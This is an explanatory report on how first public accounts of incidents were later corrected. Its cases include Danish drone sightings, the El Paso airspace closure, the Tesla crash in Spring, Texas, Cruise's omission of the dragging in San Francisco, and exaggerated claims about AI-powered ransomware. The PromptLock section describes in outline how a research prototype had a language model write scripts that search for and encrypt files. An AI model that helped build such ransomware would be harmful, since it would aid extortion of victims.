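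One piece of evidence points weakly towards a real object. Jørgenssen (2026), in *Politiet har ikke beviser for droner*, reported that unidentified objects had flown at more than 100 km/h. A participant in *Copenhagen airport closure due to reported drone activity*, a thread on the sceptics' forum Metabunk, gave more detail, writing that the Technical University of Denmark had reportedly spent eight months on the airport's radar data and found two tracks it could not explain. One was on the main radar, moving over the sea at about 100 km/h, and the other was on a radar meant for birds. The participant, who had doubted the drones from the start, suspected that the tracks were atmospheric echoes. They could also have come from a drone, so they are a reason not to rule one out, but they fall far short of showing that two large drones hovered over the airport.

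The broadcaster TV 2 asked all 12 Danish police districts what they had found, and B.T.'s *Medie* (2026) summarised the answers on 24 June. Eight districts had reached a conclusion, and none of them could say with certainty that there had been illegal drones. The other four, including Copenhagen, had not yet answered or were not ready to share their findings.

The eight did not all use the same words. South and Southern Jutland Police had found no evidence of "unlawful drone flight of a security-related nature", wording that does not rule out a harmless hobbyist. They also said that some reports had quickly turned out very probably not to concern drones. South-East Jutland Police had checked radar, telephone data, surveillance cameras and witnesses, and could neither confirm nor reject illegal drone activity.

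Wammen defended the government's reaction on the day the Copenhagen case closed. He said that adversaries in hybrid warfare, which mixes sabotage, cyberattacks and other hostile acts short of open war, do not reveal themselves, so some cases might never be fully explained. The government had used the same argument in parliament the previous autumn. A careful saboteur could indeed leave no trace, but the lack of evidence cannot count in favour of an attack, because the police would also find no trace of a drone if witnesses had misidentified an aeroplane. A single fruitless investigation is weak evidence either way, but a drone campaign over many sites should have given the police many chances to find a crashed drone, clear footage or a pilot. They found none in any of the eight districts, which makes a large campaign less likely but does not show that every report was wrong.

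### How the search produced another sighting

After the first report, the authorities sent up a police helicopter to look for the drones. Later that evening one of the witness's colleagues took an aircraft for another drone, and police afterwards told the colleague it was their helicopter. In this confirmation loop, the response to an alert creates what looks like new evidence for it. The same may have happened at Gatwick, where the chief constable acknowledged that some people who reported drones might have seen the ones his officers had launched.

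The loop explains only part of the evening. The helicopter took off because of the first report, so it cannot have caused that report, and sUAS News describes only one sighting of the helicopter. The other aircraft, a training plane from Roskilde, was already in the area with clearance to fly and had nothing to do with the search. According to the same account, experts who analysed a grainy phone video filmed by another colleague identified its large moving light as that plane and the small object zigzagging beside it as lens flare, a reflection inside the camera.

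These identifications are more certain for the video than for what the first witness saw. She described a square object about 1.5 metres across, like a robotic lawnmower, with rounded corners and a propeller at each corner. She also described a smaller, round object that moved faster. If she saw the smaller object directly, lens flare cannot explain it, because flare occurs only in the camera. The video may have later shaped her memory. She had also told investigators that she had never seen a drone except on screen, and the size of a distant light is hard to judge in the dark.

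Accounts of her present view differ. According to a summary by sUAS News, she watched the video again with journalists and agreed that it could easily show a small aircraft. A post in *Copenhagen airport closure due to reported drone activity* says she stands by her story and does not believe the police. The accounts could both be right, since she might accept that explanation of the video and still trust her memory.

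It is established that she reported drones, that the authorities closed the airspace because of such reports, and that at least one later report concerned the police helicopter. The identification of the training plane rests on expert analysis that the police accepted. It is a fairly good inference that she had been watching the same plane, and a weaker one that the helicopter sighting kept the airport closed for longer, since nobody has published a record of which report influenced which decision. The headline "The Drone That Wasn't" therefore claimed more in May 2026 than the police were willing to say in June.

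A slower and larger loop may have operated at military sites. Danish military units sent in nearly 200 special reports of things in the air between 22 September and 6 October 2025. The number rose while the military was putting more people on watch. More observers would notice more real drones, but also more planes, satellites and bright stars, so the increase alone is weak evidence of how many drones there were. Forsvarskommandoen admitted that it had no clear picture of normal drone activity over its bases before or during the operation, which made it hard to judge how unusual the situation was.

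The military added to the problem by heading these reports "drone incident" until 29 September, even when nobody had validated the sighting. It then changed the heading to "report of air observation", and from the next day it used a new method to estimate how likely each object was to be a drone. Multiple reports strengthen a case only to the extent that they are independent, and reports from soldiers who have all just heard of a drone over the capital are not.

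### The military's different answer

On 19 June 2026, six days before the Copenhagen police finding, Defence Minister Jeppe Bruus announced that there had been drones over Denmark the previous autumn. B.T.'s *Forsvaret konkluderer at der var droner i Danmark* (2026) reported that he and the chief of defence, Michael Hyldgaard, relied on soldiers' reports and technical information. Neither would say whether they knew where the drones had come from, and Hyldgaard said the evaluation had not covered this. But *Dansk forsvar var for dårlig rustet mot dronene* (Hole, 2026) quotes him as saying that one could work out who it was by putting all the elements together.

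The claim in the evaluation is more modest than the one in the announcement. According to the evaluation, the reports varied in quality, many uncertainties remained, and very probably not all of the reports concerned drones, but "in several cases" they did. The better examples do not rely on eyesight alone. On 25 September the crew of a military vessel reported several drones, seen directly and with thermal equipment, four of which surrounded the ship. The next day observers at an air base also confirmed sightings with thermal equipment, then tried to jam the drones as they flew over, without visible effect. In another incident that day, reports from an air base continued for about six hours. Soldiers tried jamming and once fired a shotgun, but nobody found a crashed drone afterwards.

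A thermal camera can distinguish a warm object from a reflection in a lens, but it cannot by itself distinguish a drone from a distant aeroplane. The unclassified summary contains no images or recordings, so outsiders cannot check the identifications. Still, the airport case does not prove that there were no drones anywhere in Denmark. The military and the police mostly examined different places, the evaluation did not consider other authorities' investigations, and a detective building a criminal case needs stronger proof than a commander reviewing his own response.

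One of the evaluation's examples is seriously disputed. On 28 September, soldiers at the Borris training area fired 43 rifle shots at a supposed drone. According to Forsvarskommandoen, a staff member noticed a flying object at about 20:05, and a flight-tracking service indicated a commercial aircraft at 2,800 metres. Ten minutes later, people in several parts of the camp saw something that witnesses put at 150 to 200 metres. The soldiers fired at about 20:20, after it had passed over the camp. Air traffic data showed no relevant flight at that time, so the command thought the soldiers were unlikely to have shot at a manned aircraft.

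A documentary by the public broadcaster DR had reported in May that the soldiers had probably fired at a Norwegian airliner on its way to Billund. After the evaluation appeared, TV 2 found messages from residents of the neighbouring town, according to a post in the Metabunk thread. One resident had written at 20:09 that the soldiers had just fired at a plane, and the residents remembered no later gunfire. If those times are right, the shots came much closer to the airliner's passage than the command said, and its check of the air traffic at 20:20 does not rule out the airliner. This account is second-hand, but the times of phone messages are easy to verify. Another post said that the armed forces had still not explained the discrepancy a month later.

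Members of parliament had hoped for clearer answers from the evaluation. B.T.'s *Skuffede forsvarsordførere savner tydeligere svar i droneevaluering* (2026) reported that Alex Ahrendtsen, defence spokesman of the Danish People's Party, said it contained no smoking gun and that clear answers would have to wait for the police. Six days later, the police had no clear answers either.

As a result of the evaluation, the military now trains its people to recognise and report drones, and it is combining acoustic sensors, radio-frequency sensors and cameras into a single picture of the airspace. These changes would help to identify false alarms as well as real intruders. But the evaluation covered how well the armed forces had responded, and nobody has published a comparable review of whether closing an airport for four hours or banning civilian drones was proportionate to the evidence at the time.

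### Sixty incidents in eleven countries

To see how the Danish reports fitted into the European pattern, the Dutch newspaper Trouw used Dronewatch, an online drone news platform, to review about 60 reported incidents in 11 countries between August and November 2025. It looked for visual evidence, radar data or debris that could confirm a drone and show its origin. The Moscow Times published the main results in English.

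| What the review found | Incidents | Share of the 58 classified |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed Russian drone | 4 | 7% |
| Hobby or tourist drone | 3 | 5% |
| Something other than a drone | 11 | 19% |
| Could not be verified | 40 | 69% |

The Moscow Times says in one place that at least 14 reports turned out to be ordinary aircraft, helicopters, ships or stars. That figure appears to combine the 11 objects that were not drones with the three harmless hobby drones.

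The count shows that Russian drones were not known to be behind most of the sightings. It is less useful for estimating the base rate, the share of such reports in which the threat is real. That share is 7% if none of the 40 unverified incidents involved a Russian drone and 76% if all of them did. The resolved cases cannot be assumed to represent the others, because some kinds of event are much easier to resolve. A crashed drone leaves debris, and a flight schedule can identify an airliner, but a drone that flies home leaves very little evidence. The sample also depends on what people reported and newspapers covered, and it counts each incident once, however many drones were involved.

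The four confirmed cases happened in Poland, Romania and Moldova, which all border Ukraine. Each was confirmed by physical evidence, either because NATO aircraft had shot the drones down or because investigators had identified the wreckage. Around twenty drones crossed into Poland on the night of 9 to 10 September 2025, less than two weeks before the Copenhagen closure, so Danish ministers were responding to a real danger. A government that had dismissed every report as mass misidentification would have been wrong about Poland, where the consequences could have been far worse than some cancelled flights.

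Evidence of drones over eastern Poland is nevertheless of little help in identifying a light over Copenhagen, hundreds of kilometres from the war. An average for all of Europe understates the likelihood of a Russian drone near Ukraine's border and probably overstates it elsewhere. Frederiksen and the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, both suggested that Russia might be behind the Scandinavian flights. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, cautioned in September that the source remained unclear, an assessment that has held up better than theirs.

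### El Paso and the party balloon

The closure in El Paso, Texas, five months later began when US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) used an anti-drone laser on loan from the military near the city in the week of 9 February 2026. El Paso lies next to the Mexican border and the army base at Fort Bliss. Late on Tuesday 10 February, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered the airspace around the city closed for ten days, citing "special security reasons". The order stopped airliners, cargo planes and medical flights, and local officials had almost no warning. The FAA lifted it before 7 a.m. the next day and said that commercial aviation was not under threat.

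Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy then said that the FAA and the Pentagon had dealt with a "cartel drone incursion" and neutralised the threat. Other officials, speaking anonymously to American news organisations, contradicted this the same day. They said the FAA had closed the airspace because it and the Pentagon disagreed about whether the laser was safe to use near passenger planes, and that at least one target had turned out to be a party balloon. Veronica Escobar, who represents El Paso in Congress, said the cartel explanation did not match what Congress had been told.

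A drug cartel's drone near El Paso would not have been surprising. A homeland security official told Congress in 2025 that the government had detected more than 27,000 drones within 500 metres of the southern border in the last six months of 2024, or about 150 a day. This makes it more plausible that the drone Duffy described was there, but less plausible that it caused the closure, since the FAA had not issued such an order for the others. A ten-day closure also fits an unresolved dispute over a weapon that might be fired again better than it fits a single drone that the military had already dealt with.

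No agency publicly withdrew the cartel explanation in the following weeks, and none released images, radar data or wreckage to support it. The incident was therefore neither retracted nor formally reattributed, which left two incompatible accounts, one from a named minister and one from anonymous sources. The balloon account is more likely because it explains the length of the order and its sudden end, but it has not been established to the standard of a published investigation.

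The first witness in Copenhagen described what she thought she had seen and admitted that she knew little about drones. The police could not verify her account, probably because the necessary evidence did not exist. In El Paso, the people who aimed the laser had sensors and records, and the government could probably have settled the matter quickly by publishing them. Better cameras and radar would help verify honest sightings like the one in Copenhagen, but they would not help when agencies already have the answer and disagree about what to tell the public.

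The El Paso closure did not prompt Congress to let state and local police bring down drones, because the annual defence law of December 2025 had already done so. After the closure, members of Congress asked for briefings, and Senator Tammy Duckworth called for an investigation by inspectors general. Coordination between the agencies had not improved much by 26 February, when the FAA closed more airspace near Fort Hancock, about 80 kilometres down the border. The military had used a laser to shoot down a drone that it considered threatening, but the drone belonged to CBP.

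## Automated-driving crashes first described wrongly in Texas (2021) and San Francisco (2023)

Car crashes are usually easier to investigate than lights over a runway, because many cars record data on speed, seat belts and airbags, and robotaxis also film their surroundings. In two crashes, such evidence corrected the first public account. Early reports of a crash in Texas suggested that Tesla's driver-assistance software might have been at fault, but federal investigators found that the car's intoxicated owner had been at the wheel. In San Francisco, a robotaxi company said that another car had hit a pedestrian but omitted that its own car had then dragged her along the road.

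### The empty driver's seat in Spring

At about 9:07 p.m. on 17 April 2021, a Tesla Model S ran off a residential road in Spring, a suburb of Houston, hit a tree and caught fire. The 59-year-old owner and his 69-year-old passenger died. First responders found one man in the front passenger seat and the other in the back, according to CBS News. Constable Mark Herman told reporters that nobody had been in the driver's seat. InsideEVs' *NTSB* names him as the source of the first account.

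Herman's office used the men's positions after the fire to infer where they had been when the car crashed. News coverage then attributed the crash to Tesla's Autopilot, which seemed the only thing that could have been driving with nobody at the wheel. Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver must stay attentive. Shepardson and Jin recalled in a Reuters report that the police statement had raised questions about Tesla's systems and led to widespread coverage. Tesla disputed the account.

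The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers, published its findings in three stages, beginning with its *Preliminary Report* of 10 May 2021. Footage from the owner's home security camera showed him getting into the driver's seat and his passenger getting in beside him. The car then travelled about 550 feet (170 metres) before leaving the road.

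Investigators also tested a similar Tesla at the crash site. Autopilot needs both Traffic Aware Cruise Control, which manages speed, and Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, to be on. The cruise control would switch on there, but Autosteer would not, and the road had no painted lane lines.

This was strong evidence against Autopilot's involvement, but it did not settle who was driving, because the owner could in principle have changed seats once he was out of the camera's view. CBS News' *NTSB Says Texas Tesla Owner Got Into Driver's Seat Before Deadly Crash* noted that the preliminary report did not explain why the police had found the seat empty. The NTSB (2021) warned readers not to draw conclusions about the cause, and ABC13's *Tesla owner seen on video entering driver's seat before fiery crash* (2021) reported that law enforcement still insisted nobody had been behind the wheel.

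The fire had destroyed the storage device in the car's console, but investigators recovered the damaged restraint control module, a small computer that can record speed, belt use and airbag deployment, and took it to the NTSB's laboratory. On 21 October 2021 the NTSB (2021) announced that both front seats had been occupied when the car crashed and that an impact, rather than the fire, had damaged the steering wheel. CBS News reported that both men had their belts buckled. In the last five seconds the car had reached 67 mph (108 km/h) on a road with a 30 mph limit, and the accelerator pedal had at times been pressed to 98.8% of its range.

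The pedal reading is especially useful because cruise control can accelerate a car without pressing the pedal. A change of seats is also hard to imagine, because a car accelerating steadily from a standstill to 67 mph covers 550 feet in about eleven seconds. That leaves little time for the driver to climb out of his seat and for someone or something else to press the accelerator.

In its final report, on 8 February 2023, the NTSB said the driver's seat was empty because the driver had apparently moved to the back after hitting the front airbag hard enough to bend the steering wheel (Fortune, 2023). The investigators also ruled out cruise control alone as the explanation for the car's speed. Electrek reported that cruise control would not take the car above roughly 30 mph on that road, and that it accelerated more gently than the car had in the recorded data. Shepardson and Jin added that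 the data showed no use of Autopilot since this owner had bought the car.

The NTSB's *Electric Vehicle Run-off-Road Crash and Postcrash Fire* gives the probable cause as the driver's "excessive speed and failure to control his car", which it attributes to alcohol intoxication combined with two sedating antihistamines.

This reattribution is stronger than the one in Illinois, where investigators had not established why the pump failed. The camera, the recorder and the steering wheel all showed that the owner was driving, and none of this evidence relied on Tesla's account. The NTSB also had little reason to favour Tesla, since the two had been at odds for years, as Electrek noted. Nobody saw the driver move to the back seat, so that is the least certain part, but the conclusion about who was driving does not depend on it.

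The first evidence against the Autopilot explanation emerged after 23 days, the finding that someone had been driving after about six months, and the cause after nearly 22 months. The remedies also changed, since tighter restrictions on Autopilot would not have prevented the crash. The NTSB used the crash to argue for systems that detect an impaired driver, technology that limits speeding, and clearer instructions to firefighters on burning batteries.

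### The reporting order of June 2021

On 29 June 2021, ten weeks after the crash in Spring, Texas, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, ordered manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes involving automated systems. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) does not mention Spring or any other particular crash, so its text does not show whether the Spring crash prompted it.

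NHTSA gave more general reasons. For cars that drive themselves, it argued that sensors and software create "new and unique risks", which can change whenever a company updates the software. For Level 2 driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed together, it worried about the unusual division of work between car and driver, and about drivers relying too much on the system. It also pointed out that vehicle safety law is preventive, so the agency can look for defects before anyone is injured.

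NHTSA's *Emergency Clearance Request* (2021), sent to the White House budget office the day before, comes closer to citing incidents. It asked for approval within one business day because "recent crashes" involving such systems had caused deaths and serious injuries, but it did not list the crashes. Officials may have been thinking of the Spring crash, though they had reason to know it was a poor example, since the agency was assisting the NTSB's investigation and the preliminary report had been public for seven weeks.

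The order would have had a sound basis without the Spring crash. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explained that the older reporting system did not identify which vehicles had these technologies and collected reports only every three months. Under that system, a company did not have to report a death unless someone had claimed or alleged a defect. The order is best described as following the crash without citing it.

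NHTSA designed the order to collect unverified reports. A company must report a crash after receiving any "notice" of it, including a news story, a customer complaint or a lawsuit, whether or not the company has checked the facts. The order applies if the automated system was on at any point from 30 seconds before the crash to the end of the crash. It uses staged reporting, in which fuller reports follow a quick, incomplete first one. NHTSA has since relaxed the timetable, most recently in an April 2025 amendment.

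| Requirement | June 2021 | After the April 2025 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| First report of a death, hospital treatment or a struck pedestrian or cyclist | Within 1 day | Within 5 days |
| Fixed follow-up report | On day 10 | None |
| Later updates | In the following month, for any important new fact | In the following month, for important changes to listed items |
| Less serious crashes of fully automated cars | All, monthly | Monthly, if damage probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated car struck something |
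| Month with no crash to report | Report required | No report |

Companies had complained that the one-day deadline was burdensome and made inaccurate reports more likely. NHTSA mentioned both complaints but gave mainly practical reasons for the change. Companies had to keep staff available at weekends and on holidays, the agency often took several days to follow up, and most companies contacted it directly after a particularly serious crash. None of this suggests that the correction in Texas prompted the change.

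The order is still in force. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (May 2026) reports that the agency decided, after 14 public comments, to keep it in its current form. NHTSA asked the budget office to renew its approval for three years and said it planned to turn the order into a regulation. At the time, the order named 106 companies, and NHTSA expected about 9,600 responses a year.

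Some commenters had asked for independent verification of the reports. NHTSA refused, arguing that checks would delay information it needs "while the evidence is still fresh" and that it investigates further where necessary. This is reasonable for a system meant to help investigators decide where to look. However, a report in the public database is therefore an allegation until someone investigates it, and it is a misuse of the reports to count them as confirmed failures of automation.

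NHTSA estimates that companies may need to update 9% of their first reports on Level 2 crashes and 4% of those on crashes of fully automated cars, which tend to record more data. These figures are a poor measure of accuracy because they cover only the updates that companies submit. A report looks complete if the company leaves something out and never adds it. The American consumer organization Consumer Reports welcomed the 2025 decision to keep the reporting order but criticised the new version for doing little about underreporting, of which there had already been a serious case.

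### What Cruise left out in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman in San Francisco, and she landed in front of a driverless car run by Cruise, a robotaxi company 80% owned by General Motors (GM). Bloomberg News reported that the robotaxi braked hard but ran over her, then tried to pull over as a safety manoeuvre. It drove on for 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7 mph with the woman still underneath.

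Cruise first wanted to correct people who blamed its car for the original collision, because the human-driven Nissan had hit the woman first. Fortune (2024) reported that, in making this point, the company showed the media an incomplete video and did not correct the impression it left. Cruise's account was misleading even though it was right that the human driver had started the accident.

Cruise's leaders and more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging by the morning of 3 October, according to the programmer Dan Luu's published notes on a later review by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise and GM had hired. The company briefed regulators and other officials that day, but nobody had told the employees who gave the briefings. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reported that they learned of the dragging while watching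 the video with the officials.

Cruise planned to play officials a 45-second video of the whole event and let it "speak for itself", assuming they would notice the dragging and ask about it. But in three meetings, a poor internet connection kept the video from playing properly. Gizmodo reported that the picture froze and went black, and that the Cruise employees did not tell the officials what they had missed.

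The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for automated cars in the state, learned of the dragging from another government agency, which Bloomberg News identified as NHTSA. The DMV then asked Cruise for the footage and received it on 13 October, according to its suspension order. It suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, and the public learned why. The correction lag was about three weeks, and the DMV had the full video for the last eleven days of it.

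Cruise denied hiding anything. A spokesperson told CalMatters (2023) that the company had shown the DMV the complete video several times on 3 October. The DMV stood by its order, and the California Highway Patrol supported the DMV. The law firm's findings in January 2024 suggest that both sides could have believed their own version, because Cruise's employees thought they had played the whole video but officials had not seen all of it.

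The lawyers interviewed 88 employees and contractors and examined more than 200,000 documents. Cruise reported in its summary that the evidence did not establish any intent to mislead regulators at the briefings. Cruise and GM had paid for the review, so its criticisms of the company deserve more trust than its conclusion about intent. That conclusion was also narrow, since it concerned what employees had told officials in meetings and not the written reports that Cruise also had to file.

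### The permit, the penalties and the company

The DMV immediately suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and for its public service, with no end date, according to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). Unlike the federal order of 2021, the suspension explicitly cites the incident. The DMV's first ground was that the car's attempt to pull over had increased the risk to the woman and suggested that Cruise's cars might not respond safely when a pedestrian was involved. The second was misrepresentation, because Cruise had, in the DMV's words, "failed to disclose" the manoeuvre at the meeting on 3 October.

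The second ground matters for incident reporting in general because the DMV treated an omission as a form of misrepresentation. A rule against false statements alone might have let Cruise argue that everything its employees told officials was true. The DMV wrote only that the manoeuvre "may have caused" further harm, and did not claim to know how much of the woman's injury came from the dragging and how much from the two collisions.

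Cruise soon took its driverless cars off the road nationwide. The following May, Fortune (2024) reported that GM had replaced nearly all of Cruise's management and laid off nearly a quarter of its almost 4,000 employees. Carscoops reported that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices what companies tell investors, had opened inquiries.

The fines were modest for a company of Cruise's size. In June 2024 the California Public Utilities Commission, which also licenses robotaxi services, approved a $112,500 penalty against Cruise for withholding information. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million because its early reports under the federal crash-reporting order had omitted the dragging. In November 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay another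 $500,000 in a deal that deferred prosecution. That admission makes the law firm's mild conclusion about the meetings look less reassuring, although the admission and the conclusion concerned different communications.

Cruise never resumed its driverless service in San Francisco, and GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. GM attributed the decision to the cost of expansion and growing competition, and it might have done the same without the crash. But the incident very probably contributed, because the suspension shut Cruise out of its main market and set it back a year while rivals continued to operate.

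It is harder to tell how much of the damage came from the omission. If Cruise had described the dragging on 3 October, the DMV would still have had grounds to suspend its permits, because a car had driven off with a person underneath. But the company could have presented the problem as a fault it had found and intended to fix, and regulators would have had less reason to doubt its other reports. All the fines concerned reporting rather than the car's driving.

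### Why understatement is harder to catch

The Texas correction shifted blame away from the automated system, while the San Francisco correction shifted some blame onto one. A government worried only about exaggeration might require better evidence before officials or companies publicly blame new technology. That rule could have stopped the police from announcing that nobody had been driving in the Spring crash, but it would not have affected Cruise's account, which was accurate about the Nissan and did not blame the technology.

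Exaggerated reports also tend to attract people who want to disprove them. The report that a driverless Tesla had killed two men was international news, and Tesla had a commercial reason to contest it. Cruise's account gave reporters no obvious reason to investigate further. The person most likely to dispute it was seriously injured, and the people who knew the whole story worked for the company. An understated report can therefore last longer than an exaggerated one, even when there is better evidence against it.

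Three weeks was a short lag for this kind of error, partly because of luck. If NHTSA had not mentioned the car's second movement, the DMV might have had no reason to ask for more footage. Regulators can rely less on such conversations by routinely requesting the original recording of a serious crash, including the period after the first impact, and comparing it with the company's written account.

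Both corrections required recorded data and an authority that could obtain it. Cruise had the data from the first night, but the public account changed only after a regulator with power over the company's permits had the video. In Spring, Texas, the NTSB had the authority and a laboratory, but fire damage to the car's electronics helps explain why it took six months to establish who was in the driver's seat.

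Undamaged data can shorten that wait considerably. On 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 left a road in Katy, in the same Texas county, and crashed into a house. Within 26 days, NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) reported from the car's electronic data that the driver had been using Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system and had intervened manually before the crash. The NTSB labelled this information preliminary, but it gave the public a basis for discussing the roles of driver and software, which was missing in the first weeks after the Spring crash.

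NHTSA compares companies' filings with police reports, news stories and consumer complaints to check that they are reporting the crashes they should. This can uncover a crash that a company never reported, but it would have been less useful for finding Cruise's omission in October 2023, when reporters had seen only the incomplete video that the company showed them.

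## The "first AI-powered ransomware" and the claim that AI drives 80% of attacks (2025)

Investigators in Texas and San Francisco had recordings of how a car had moved, but criminals who extort money online rarely leave a record of the tools they used, so claims about AI's role in their attacks are hard to check. Two such claims spread widely in 2025, both about ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files, and often also copies them, so that criminals can demand payment. A security company announced the first AI-powered ransomware, which turned out to be a university experiment. Earlier that year, a paper by researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management and another security company had attributed 80% of ransomware attacks to attackers who used AI. MIT later withdrew the paper.

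### A program without victims

On 26 August 2025, ESET, a security company based in Bratislava, announced "the first known AI-powered ransomware", which it named PromptLock (ESET, 2025). Its researchers had found samples on VirusTotal, a Google website where people upload suspicious files to see whether antivirus products recognise them.

PromptLock carried plain-language instructions, which it passed to a freely available OpenAI language model. The model wrote short scripts to search a computer's files and copy or encrypt them. Ordinary ransomware arrives with its harmful code already written, but PromptLock's was new each time, so antivirus software might have trouble recognising the program from one attack to the next.

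ESET knew almost nothing about where the samples came from, and told CyberScoop only that someone in the United States had uploaded them (*NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’*). An upload is weak evidence of a crime, since victims, criminals and researchers all have reasons to upload such files. The instructions also suggested a test, because they included a Bitcoin address reportedly linked to Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous creator of Bitcoin, and a criminal who used the program unchanged would not have received the ransom. ESET had already said in its first announcement that it had not seen PromptLock in actual attacks and thought it was a proof of concept or unfinished work.

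The program came from New York University's Tandon School of Engineering. *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a prototype for testing whether a language model could carry out the stages of a ransomware attack without human help. Lead author Md Raz told CyberScoop that the team had uploaded it to VirusTotal during final testing. The team did not clearly mark its academic origin, according to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*.

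In the laboratory, the models correctly flagged between 63% and 96% of the sensitive files, depending on the type of machine, and a complete run would have cost about $0.70 on a commercial AI service (iTnews). Each test began with the program already running on the target computer, and Raz and colleagues did not cover how an attacker would get it there, spread it to other machines or negotiate a payment. The prototype is therefore good evidence that a model can do the middle part of an attack, but not that anyone had used one to complete a real attack.

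### Two days or eight

The university and ESET appear to disagree about how long the confusion lasted. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* puts it at two days, while ESET dated its correction 3 September, eight days after the announcement.

The two-day figure probably counts to 28 August, when Raz and colleagues posted their paper and anyone who compared it with ESET's description could have made the connection. Security Boulevard's *NYU Scientists Develop, ESET Detects First AI-Powered Ransomware* (2025) places the team's contact with ESET in the week after the paper came out, which fits ESET's date better. The correction lag was therefore eight days. Infosecurity Magazine (2025) added the academic origin to its story on 5 September, ten days after the announcement.

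The answer came in eight days, compared with two years for Oldsmar, mainly because the people who knew it wanted to give it. They had a paper to publicise and had not broken into anyone's computer. Raz called the episode "a stroke of luck" and told CyberScoop that the coverage had spread widely because the program "was presented as in the wild", meaning in real use.

### What ESET conceded and what it kept

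ESET wrote in its update that the university's prototype "closely resembles" the samples and that this supported its earlier belief that PromptLock was a proof of concept. It added that "our findings remain valid", because the samples were still the first known case of AI-powered ransomware.

ESET was justified in much of this. It had not reported any victims, so it had no such claim to retract. Its claim to a "first" holds if "ransomware" means a type of program, regardless of who wrote it or why, but not if the word implies that criminals used the program to extort money. "AI-powered" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a criminal used AI to write the ransomware beforehand or that, as with PromptLock, the ransomware queries a model while it runs.

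Raz and colleagues claimed only to be the first to demonstrate a complete ransomware attack directed by a language model. They acknowledged an earlier prototype called BlackMamba, a keystroke recorder that also had a model write its code as it ran. Splunk, which sells security monitoring software, calls PromptLock the first known malware to use generative AI to carry out an attack on its *Analytics Story* page. That description overlooks BlackMamba, which can't be excluded for being a prototype because PromptLock was one too.

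ESET's message was misleading in suggesting that criminals had crossed a threshold. Its press release of 27 August called the discovery "a potential turning point in how cybercriminals operate" (ESET, 2025). The release also described PromptLock as a proof of concept, but one by an unknown author is not evidence of how cybercriminals operate. Even if every factual statement in the release was true, a hurried reader would conclude that a gang had built the program. The release still carried no correction in July 2026.

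Some coverage then dropped ESET's caveat that it had not seen the ransomware used in attacks. Tom's Hardware's *The first AI-powered ransomware has been discovered* ran a subheading that credited "hackers" with finally finding a practical use for AI models that run locally. CyberScoop wrote in September that ESET had claimed to find the ransomware "in the wild". Infosecurity Magazine's original story kept the caveat, so reporters who read the whole announcement could get this right. The announcement also misled readers, but the headlines contained plainer errors.

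Some accounts of the correction also exaggerated ESET's mistake. ESET's experts had suspected from the first day that the files were a proof of concept, and missed only that their makers were academics. But iTnews wrote that ESET had assessed the files as functional ransomware made by malicious actors, and Digital Watch's *Ransomware 3.0 raises alarm over AI-generated cyber threats* reported that ESET had mistaken them for live malware. NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware* also describes analysts mistaking the prototype for real malware. This exaggeration makes the prototype seem more convincing than it was. Raz, for example, told iTnews that the alarm showed such systems to be "sophisticated enough to deceive security experts".

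ESET's update named an author for PromptLock where ESET had previously named none, so it is neither a retraction nor quite a reattribution. The OECD's AI incident monitor classed PromptLock as a hazard rather than an incident because it had harmed nobody (OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025)).

The university team could easily have avoided the confusion. It withheld scripts and other material from the public for fear that attackers would use them, yet it placed the program, unlabelled, on a site where security companies look for new threats. A label might have spoiled a test of whether antivirus products would detect the program unaided, but the team could have told the companies about the program as soon as the test was over.

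### Where the 80.83% came from

The second claim looked more solid because it came with a large dataset and a percentage to two decimal places. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a working paper by Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues dated 10 April 2025, analysed about 2,800 ransomware attacks and stated that 80.83% of the events recorded in 2024 "were attributed to threat actors utilizing AI".

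Read literally, that describes the attackers and leaves open whether they used AI in each attack. If a gang had once used a chatbot to polish an email, every attack it carried out that year would count. But the subtitle was "When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven", and the same claim appeared in the executive summary.

The difference is easy to see in a formula. If group *i* carried out *nᵢ* attacks and AI played a real part in a fraction *aᵢ* of them, the share of all *N* attacks that involved AI is

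share = (a₁n₁ + a₂n₂ + … ) / N

Siegel and colleagues counted each group's attacks but did not measure what fraction of them used AI. They labelled eight groups "AI-enabled" and counted all of their attacks, which amounts to assuming that every one used AI. If those groups had used AI in one attack out of ten, the same data would have given about 8%.

The result therefore depended entirely on the labels, and the sources cited for most of them look weak.

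| Group | Attacks in 2024 | Source cited for the AI label |
|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | CISA advisory |
| RansomHub | 548 | CISA advisory |
| Akira | 314 | Web page predicting AI-driven attacks in 2025 |
| BlackBasta | 189 | CISA advisory |
| ALPHV (BlackCat) | 155 | CISA advisory |
| Cactus | 93 | Security company's account of stopping an infection |
| DragonForce | 84 | Security company's page on one attack |
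| Funksec | 74 | Security company's report on a group "powered by AI" |
| **All eight** | **2,272** | |

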